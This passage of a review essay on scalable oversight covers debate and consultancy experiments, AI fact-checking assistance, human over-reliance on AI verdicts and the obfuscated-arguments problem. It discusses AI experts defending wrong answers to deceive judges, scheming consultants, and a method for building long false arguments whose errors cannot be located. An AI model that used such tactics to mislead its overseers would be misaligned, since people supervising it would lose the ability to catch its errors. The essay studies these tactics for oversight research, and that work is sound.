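The error analyses are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. Michael and colleagues' percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each set-up, so the 52% is 13 consultancies and the 46% is 11 debates. Khan and colleagues had 161 mistakes to examine. In both studies, the people classifying the errors knew the right answer, which makes a better quotation easier to spot. Neither team reports how often honest experts chose poor evidence in debates that the judge got right, so it is hard to know how many of the mistakes the poor evidence caused.

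### Evidence or rebuttal

Unlike consultancy, debate gives judges quotations for both answers, lets them compare the two cases side by side, and lets each expert challenge the other's claims. Neither human experiment included a condition in which judges saw only the snippets from both sides, so neither can show which of these features made the difference.

This also explains why the results don't contradict Parrish and colleagues' finding that arguments added nothing to snippets. Their judges saw snippets for both answers with or without the arguments, so the comparison measured what arguments add to two-sided evidence. The experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues measured what a second expert adds to a one-sided case. If evidence for both answers accounts for most of the benefit, we would expect both sets of results.

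Michael and colleagues offer other reasons for their more positive result. Their judges could question the experts, debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, and judges could not skim the story. Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length and worked equally well without questions from the judge, which makes the first two reasons less convincing. The third remains a good candidate, because judges who could not see the story had to rely on what the experts told them.

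Arnesen and colleagues tested the components separately with an AI judge. They trained GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on the human verdicts from both studies, and used a small open model as the expert. They ran the test on 433 QuALITY questions and again did not show the judge the story.

| What the AI judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
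| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate in which each side had read the other's opening | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between a single case and a debate came from letting the judge compare both sides' cases directly. The other two came from the debate itself, and even those may partly reflect differences in how Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters and the consultants. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also did best after one or two rounds. These results, along with the AI judge that did best with quotations alone, suggest that an opponent helps mainly by presenting the evidence for the other answer.

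The results may underestimate how much rebuttal helps people. The small model was not a skilled debater, and its rebuttals may have been too weak to be useful. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest expert produced the decisive passage only after the judge and the opponent had challenged the case. An opponent may also deter lies without saying anything, because an expert who expects a reply has a reason not to invent claims. An experiment that simply removes the rebuttals from the transcript would not measure this benefit.

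### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

The ten-point advantage also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Both teams assigned the wrong answer half the time, but an AI system that people use for advice would normally be right much more often. Since judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, if the two kinds were equally common. Their accuracy with a different mixture would then be:

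accuracy = 88% × share of honest consultants + 60% × share of dishonest consultants

On these figures, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if about 86% of consultants were honest. But a judge who believed every consultant would then do slightly better, at about 86%. Real judges who knew that most consultants were honest would also become more trusting and catch fewer of the dishonest ones.

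Michael and colleagues chose the even split deliberately. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback faces an expert who may be trying to deceive them. The split also makes both answers equally likely at the start, as in a debate. They add that consultancy is a fairly strong baseline in one respect, because a persistent judge can question the consultant for as long as necessary. These are good reasons to use consultancy to measure resistance to deception, but not to measure how well people would do with an ordinary AI adviser.

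In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes letting the AI choose which answer to defend. He argues that this can work even if the AI might be scheming against its supervisors, provided developers train it to produce the most convincing answer and justification it can. If the truth is usually easier to defend convincingly, such an AI has a reason to choose it. Recchia and colleagues used a weaker version of open consultancy, without this training, as a baseline in their study of people questioning an AI that was right 75% of the time. They argue that any oversight method should beat simply deferring to the AI. In a consultancy that assigns answers at random, deferring to the AI can't achieve more than 50% accuracy.

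Khan disputed Roger's claims that open consultancy is as robust against scheming as ordinary consultancy and that it is sometimes better than debate. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one would accept it, whereas in a debate the same person would have to compare the two and choose. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable AI, but thought that when and for which tasks the difference would matter was an open empirical question.

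Khan's example supports showing judges both sides, but it doesn't show that a non-expert would choose correctly between the two proofs. In Arnesen and colleagues' results, most of the benefit also appeared when judges saw both sides. When Kenton and colleagues let AI experts choose their own answers, AI judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, which suggests that debate's advantage does not depend entirely on assigning the wrong answer half the time.

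### Later experiments with human judges

No later team seems to have repeated the hidden-story experiment with human judges. The closest study is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19. Its judges were 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argued from reference documents, either as two opposed debaters or as one consultant that was wrong half the time. Before and after three rounds of discussion, the judges said whether the claim was true.

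Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each figure comes from 448 sessions, and the ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant. The difference was concentrated among judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

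In the consultancy sessions, 75% of judges who began with the wrong answer ended up correct when the consultant argued for the right one. But 51% of judges who began with the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, for which lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy, much as in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

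These judges had opinions about the subject and may have remembered relevant facts, which is impossible with a story they have not read. The study therefore extends the comparison to a more realistic setting but does not isolate the effect of the evidence. Carro and colleagues also found that people gained from debate but not from consultancy, using scientific questions with no hidden text.

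## How people use evidence when an AI also offers a verdict

In the hidden-story experiments, judges knew that an expert might be defending a wrong answer. In ordinary use, an AI gives its own answer, which is usually right, and may add quotations, an explanation and a confidence score. The quotations help only if the person reads each one, works out what it shows and compares it with the claim. The AI's verdict lets the person skip that work. A high confidence score makes checking look unnecessary, and a fluent explanation provides a ready-made interpretation of the evidence. Skipping the work can be a sensible way to save time, but the person then accepts the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers.

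### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an AI's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Two rates therefore show how appropriately people rely on an AI: how often they follow it when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. If only two verdicts are possible, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", these rates also determine the person's accuracy:

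accuracy = (share of AI verdicts that are right × rate of following them) + (share that are wrong × rate of rejecting them)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person follows 90% of its right verdicts and rejects half of its wrong ones. The person is then right 82% of the time (72 + 10), slightly more often than the AI. If the AI improves to 95% and the person's two rates stay the same, the person is right only 88% of the time and would do better to accept every verdict. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for the person to catch and more correct verdicts to reject by mistake.

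A form of help can also raise one rate and lower the other, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Experimenters can detect this only by analyzing the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a study at Google DeepMind in which paid participants judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the right answer. The participants had no special skill in fact-checking. They could search the web but had to find the relevant pages themselves. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time.

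The team also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

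People were still more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Because they made up 15% of all the sentences, using the human votes raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The team chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

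### Snippets with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They divided raters from the same pool as before into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and spread those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output:

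- One group saw only the search results.
- Another saw the search results and the snippets that the AI had selected from them.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score.
- The last group saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The table gives accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for the conditions with the most complete figures. The 45% is calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

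| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and snippets | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, snippets, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | – | – |

Snippets raised accuracy by 6 points. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Search results alone made almost no difference, although raters who saw them spent the longest on each sentence. The AI's selection of quotations therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of material.

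The evidence of over-reliance is strong, because a drop as large as the one in the last column would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The evidence that snippets raise accuracy is weaker. The p-value is 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Snippets alone were also not statistically significantly better than most of the versions with reasoning. One of the paper's charts puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to 4 points, though the separate figures for right and wrong AI verdicts imply 67.3%.

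Jain and colleagues' results also don't show that people can resist misleading snippets. The researchers sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, and an AI can select good quotations and then misread them. Nobody had told this AI to defend a false answer. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, where programs chose sentences to support wrong answers, a single sentence roughly doubled the share of readers who picked a wrong answer.

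Warnings and a bonus did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. Every group that saw AI output also saw warnings that it could be misleading. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

Showing raters a case for each verdict caused no detectable over-reliance, but it didn't help either. The two cases contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them. The team had not trained the AI to argue for both verdicts, so this was a poor test of debate. Unlike judges in the hidden-story debates, these raters could also look for the other side's evidence themselves.

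Si and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast among 80 crowdworkers checking factual claims. People who read an AI's explanation were about as accurate as people who read retrieved passages, and they worked faster, but they over-relied on the explanation when it was wrong. Giving people explanations for both possible verdicts reduced this over-reliance, but they were still not significantly more accurate than people who read the passages.

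### Whether an explanation exposes errors

An explanation could help people catch mistakes, for instance by revealing a faulty step. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of how well explanations do this, called error verifiability. A reader first judges an AI's answers without justifications. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups by whether each answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly. To get the score, they measure readers' accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results.

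Averaging over groups prevents a reader from scoring high by trusting the AI blindly. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is 90% accurate. But that reader gets a perfect score in the two groups of right answers and zero in the two groups of wrong ones, so error verifiability is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but the study found no sign of a benefit. The students could already check most of the answers, and justifications might help people more when they can't.

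The rest of the results come from AI raters, whose judgments agreed moderately well with the students'. For these raters, justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful for spotting errors, and most of the decline was on wrong answers. Simplifying or restructuring a justification did not help consistently, and neither did rewording the least confident answers to sound unsure. Two methods that added outside information did help. In mathematics, one compared the answer with alternative solutions and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, the other had a stronger AI check each claim, then flagged the doubtful ones in a rewritten justification. The gains were modest, between 0.02 and 0.09. The method for factual questions also needs a stronger AI that people already trust, which they would not have when supervising the strongest system.

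### How practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues got their highest accuracy by routing doubtful sentences to people and showing them snippets. They repeated the snippet condition with enough raters for a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 71.3% for the earlier vote without help. Adding the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for routing to unaided people.

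That last comparison is not entirely fair to the unaided raters, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the repeat. In a third round, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Their accuracy on the doubtful ones rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, about as much as snippets had raised it before. Routing to these practised raters gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with snippets, so practice may account for much of the apparent two-point gain from snippets.

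In the third round, snippets no longer produced a significant benefit, and the AI's full output now made raters less accurate. Raters who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, 4 percentage points below unaided raters. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting the help they give as people's skills change.

The AI's snippets may still be valuable to a judge who cannot open the source. Practised fact-checkers may have needed them less because they had learned to find good pages themselves, but practice would not let a judge search a confidential file.

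### Long documents and other tasks

Rishub Jain later led a study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), that tested whether people and AI together could outdo either alone on a wider range of tasks. The tasks included hard questions about science, facts, logic and long stories, along with conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people. Sending its least certain answers to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance.

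People had little room to help, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the conversations that might involve deception, the task that matters most for supervising a dishonest system, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so it gave no basis for choosing which questions to route to people.

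The long-document questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. People could open the whole story, but the instructions encouraged them to spend no more than ten minutes on a question. Individuals were right 51.5% of the time, a majority vote 61.1% and the AI 80.6%. In Pang and colleagues' study, readers with unlimited time reached 89.1% on hard questions by majority vote, so lack of time probably held people back here. The AI may also have seen the stories in training.

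Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 16 long-document questions in the test set where the AI was least confident, this raised individual accuracy from 35.4% to 54.2%, still below the AI's 62.5%. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or the majority answer of the assisted people would have answered 14 of the 16 correctly. The people and the AI evidently made different mistakes, but 16 questions are too few to say how often that happens.

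In a larger set of 30 doubtful long-document questions, the suggestions worked best when they gave people something definite to look for in the text. On 10 of the questions, the suggestions led the majority to the right answer. On another 7, the majority missed the right answer even though it was among the suggestions, often seemingly because people had already formed an opinion from their first reading. Over-reliance was rare, and the suggestions seem to have led the majority away from the right answer on only one question.

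Across all the tasks, the two suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't count as over-reliance under Jain and colleagues' stricter test, because people did no worse than they would have unaided. But they adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, not much less than the 77% when it was right.

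The team's other method broke each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer only those the AI was unsure of. On the long-document questions, the method matched the AI's score of 62.5%. But the AI had passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people, so we can learn almost nothing about human judgment from that result.

### Questioning an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and others from QuALITY, with five minutes per question. On both tests, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded by questioning the model carefully, for example by asking for specific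 facts before an answer.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This would make sense if people answered the questions whose answers they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model.

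An invented example shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 47. A model gets 65 right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the questions. If the person answers the 30 known questions and copies the model's answers to the other 70, the pair scores about 75, well above what either scores alone. The person has not checked any of the model's answers, and would add nothing if the model also got those 30 right.

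The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if everyone questioned the model carefully. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain, and they found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants had not read the stories and so had no knowledge of their own to use. The improvement on these long texts must have come from something else, perhaps from combining the model's responses with what people found in the story.

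To take prior knowledge out of the comparison, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the team chose the questions so that the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

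Participants did catch some errors. In 72 cases they reached the right answer even though the AI's own answer, recorded before the experiment, was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions works with a confused model, but a capable dishonest model could keep its statements consistent.

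### Searching after the AI has answered

In the team's main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions in similar fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its accuracy was 75%. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

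The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Part of the problem was the quality of the questions. On the problems the AI got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Online research raised people's confidence in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, but by less than when it was right, so the research helped somewhat overall. But many people took finding no evidence against the AI's answer as support for it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

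Failing to find a contradiction is strong evidence for the AI's answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. The same is true when an opponent finds nothing to quote. Someone who starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and who would find a contradiction only 20% of the time if it were wrong, should end up just 79% sure after finding none. People without legal or medical training are probably in a similar position.

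Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's beliefs. The participants' comments support this, but a small rise would be reasonable even for an unbiased person who searched and found nothing. Asking people for their own view first did not prevent the problem, and neither did a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which the team offered to the second of two waves of participants.

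Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen it, but their scores varied much more. The two best, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled people's accuracy towards the AI's own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but a group of ten is too small to establish this.

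Searching can also strengthen a false belief when no AI is involved. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on how people judge recent news articles. Searching online to check a false article made people more likely to believe it, and the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Several unreliable sites may repeat a new false story before anyone publishes a correction, so even a careful reader can find many pages that seem to confirm the story and none that dispute it.

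## Whether evidence can replace expertise

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study could search the whole web, but many still could not tell whether the AI was right about surgery or contract law. They may never have found the right passage, in which case better excerpts would have helped, or they may have lacked the training to use any passage. The difference matters because developers hope to use these methods on questions that only specialists can answer, and eventually on questions that no person can answer.

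### The premise as an argument

The idea that evidence can stand in for expertise rests on four assumptions. The reading experiments build most of them in.

| Assumption | In the reading experiments | In a specialist subject |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks only information. | True by design, because ordinary readers of the stories supplied the answer key. | The judge might get the answer wrong even after reading everything. |
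| The decisive information fits in a few excerpts. | Usually true, but not guaranteed. | The answer may depend on a whole literature or on years of practice. |
| The judge can see what the excerpts show. | Mostly true, because the stories are in plain English. | The judge may not know what a technical passage implies. |
| Somebody who has the information has a reason to show it. | True by design in debates and in half of the consultancies. | The only expert may be the AI system under supervision. |

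The stories seriously test only the assumption about a few excerpts. It holds up fairly well, since judges in debates were usually right after seeing a small fraction of the story. The other assumptions need evidence from different subjects.

### Graduate science with the web open

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists who had, or were working towards, a PhD in the relevant field wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field answered them. People with a similar education in a different field also answered them. This second group lacked training in the subject but had almost every other resource. They could search the web freely, though they could not ask an AI, and they spent more than half an hour on the average question.

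The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The non-experts were clever and well educated, and they had the web and plenty of time, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing and the specialists' score. The specialists later recognised some of their wrong answers as clear mistakes, and discounting those raises their score to 74%.

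These figures exaggerate the usual difference between specialists and other people, because Rein and colleagues rewarded writers for questions that specialists got right and non-experts got wrong. GPQA also doesn't test whether snippets help, since nobody picked out the relevant pages for the non-experts. Some non-experts may have failed because they never found the right page, which good snippets could fix, while others may have found it and misunderstood it. The scores can't distinguish these causes, but they show that people can search the whole web and still answer wrongly.

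Some questions need less expertise than they seem to. One of Recchia and colleagues' questions asked for the best Lojban translation of a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Someone who has never seen Lojban can look up both words, so they mostly need access to a dictionary rather than skill in the language. Looking up words is less likely to be enough for a question about contract law, because the reader also has to know which rule applies and what the exceptions are.

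AI systems have since outscored the specialists. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on a subset of 198 especially hard questions. According to its *GPQA Diamond* (2026), Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores no longer distinguish them. The comparison with specialists is rough because the human figures come from the larger set. Still, a chemist checking such a model's chemistry answers is now closer to the judge's position than to the expert's.

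### Missing articles and missing skills

Kenton and colleagues compared access gaps with skill gaps directly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four AI models of different strengths judged. The questions came from nine tests, with 128 from each. In three of the tests, the answer was in an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge and had no article, so Gemini's only advantage over the judge was ability. The last test used questions about images that everyone could see.

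When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Every judge, including the weakest, was more accurate when given the article than with debate. One of these three tests was a version of GPQA in which the hidden article was a specialist's explanation of the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the questions much simpler, since a judge with a good explanation mainly has to read and understand it.

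On the five tests without an article, the effect of debate depended on the judge:

| AI judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No reliable difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger expert to learn from. On that reading, debate clearly helps a judge who lacks an article the experts have read, but it gives little or no help to a judge who is less able than the experts. These judges were models from 2024, however, and people may respond differently.

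The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 12 of them about logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules and facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows. In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, often even after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

The other 12 mistakes came from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In half of those, the dishonest debater had interpreted an ambiguous question to suit its answer. Only one of all 24 mistakes required outside information to avoid. Even perfect access to verified quotations would therefore have prevented very few of them.

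#### When the expert chooses its side

An AI adviser normally gives its own best answer, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at the sessions in which the expert defended the answer it would have chosen. That answer was correct 88% of the time on the tests with a hidden article, 84% on the tests without one and 71% on the questions with images.

Judges who heard one expert mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Right answers were far more common, so the opponent did not raise overall accuracy. When an article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate after hearing one expert than after a debate. On the other tests, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and the weaker ones did worse with debate.

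#### Checking a point without being able to solve the problem

A judge may not need the skill to answer the whole question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with newer AI models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One strong model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. All three could see the problem and the solution.

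In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, judges did better with a critic than with the proposer's defence alone. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting every solution. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after seeing a critique, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

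One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, yet the critic raised its score by 14 points. A judge who could never have found a puzzle's rule may still be able to confirm that a proposed rule gives the wrong grid in one of the examples, and someone who could not have written a program may be able to follow how it fails on a particular input. The judge needs enough skill to check the decisive point, which can be much less than the skill needed to find the answer. Programs and puzzles are unusually favourable cases, though, because a single counterexample is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

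### People judging claims without a source

The evidence from human judges is more encouraging than Kenton and colleagues' results, although there is less of it. Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about, including mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts, with up to 100 words per turn in the debates. The model had no source text to quote, so the judges had to rely on what it told them.

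Of the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they had just judged, 41.3% were right before reading it and 57.6% were right afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy among the 80 people who questioned a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest rise in any single-judge condition.

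The people who read a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues had written the false statements to sound plausible, and about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the subject as a whole, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Those participants were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards. The overall score after debate, 57.6% among 92 people, is not reliably better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct misconceptions, but much weaker evidence that it makes laypeople dependable judges.

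Combining verdicts improved accuracy somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, giving confident votes more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

The team also tested whether people had learned something more general. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements, then judged a different pair on the same subject. For example, someone might read about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them, then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Knowing that such aircraft were in service would help with both questions, but remembering which debater won would not.

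These people were right 58.4% of the time on the new question, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who judged the debated statements. But 58.4% does not differ significantly from guessing, and the data are compatible with a difference between the two groups of 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment leaves open whether anything carried over.

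The study also tests skill less than its topics suggest. Anyone can understand the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, for example. Carro and colleagues call their questions structurally simple, and the judges mainly needed facts they didn't have. A harder test would have people judge a technical inference, such as whether a set of measurements shows that a fusion reaction took place.

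#### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues' study of claims about COVID-19 differs from this one in two ways. Their AI debaters had reference documents to cite, and their judges had followed the subject for years and held definite views about it.

Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics almost equally, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. A single consultant raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered the mainstream group's from 63.4% to 56.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was bigger for the mainstream group because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

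Holding the scientifically accepted view gave people little protection and hardly helped them assess specific claims. A person can firmly believe that masks work and still not know whether a home-made cloth mask blocks fewer particles than a surgical one. People can know what experts have concluded without being able to assess a new claim as an expert would.

Firm opinions were harder to correct. After a debate, judges abandoned 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50.0% of those held with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those held with high confidence. The low-confidence group was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but someone unfamiliar with a subject may be easier to correct than someone who feels sure about it.

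### Arguments too long to check

Even an opponent with every reason to expose an error may be unable to find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false and that some step must be wrong, but couldn't say which. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

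Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Mathematicians can show that it is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. Suppose the honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors and backs this up with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater denies it, picks some number X, and argues in two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
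2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one step is false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false step for any choice of X could use that ability to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

The judge can resolve this case because testing whether a number is prime is known to be far easier than factoring it. A failure to find a mistake in the honest proof is therefore better evidence than a failure to find one in the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but they found no equivalent for the physics questions. For all the questions they were studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one.

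A debater can build a case for a false answer without special knowledge of what is true. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then asserts the claim and argues that it supports the answer. Repeating this with further claims eventually produces a case with enough false claims to support the false answer, and the debater may not know which claims are false.

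As with the conference schedule, checking steps at random is unlikely to catch a single error. If an argument has 1,000 steps and at most one error, a judge who began 50% sure that it was sound should be only about 50.5% sure after 20 successful checks. If the argument can fail only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same 20 checks should make the judge about 89% sure. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few, but they doubt that many important decisions rest on either kind.

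Having the judge check only the step the opponent disputes does not help either, because the opponent has to know which step to dispute.

#### Why experts cannot always show their reasons

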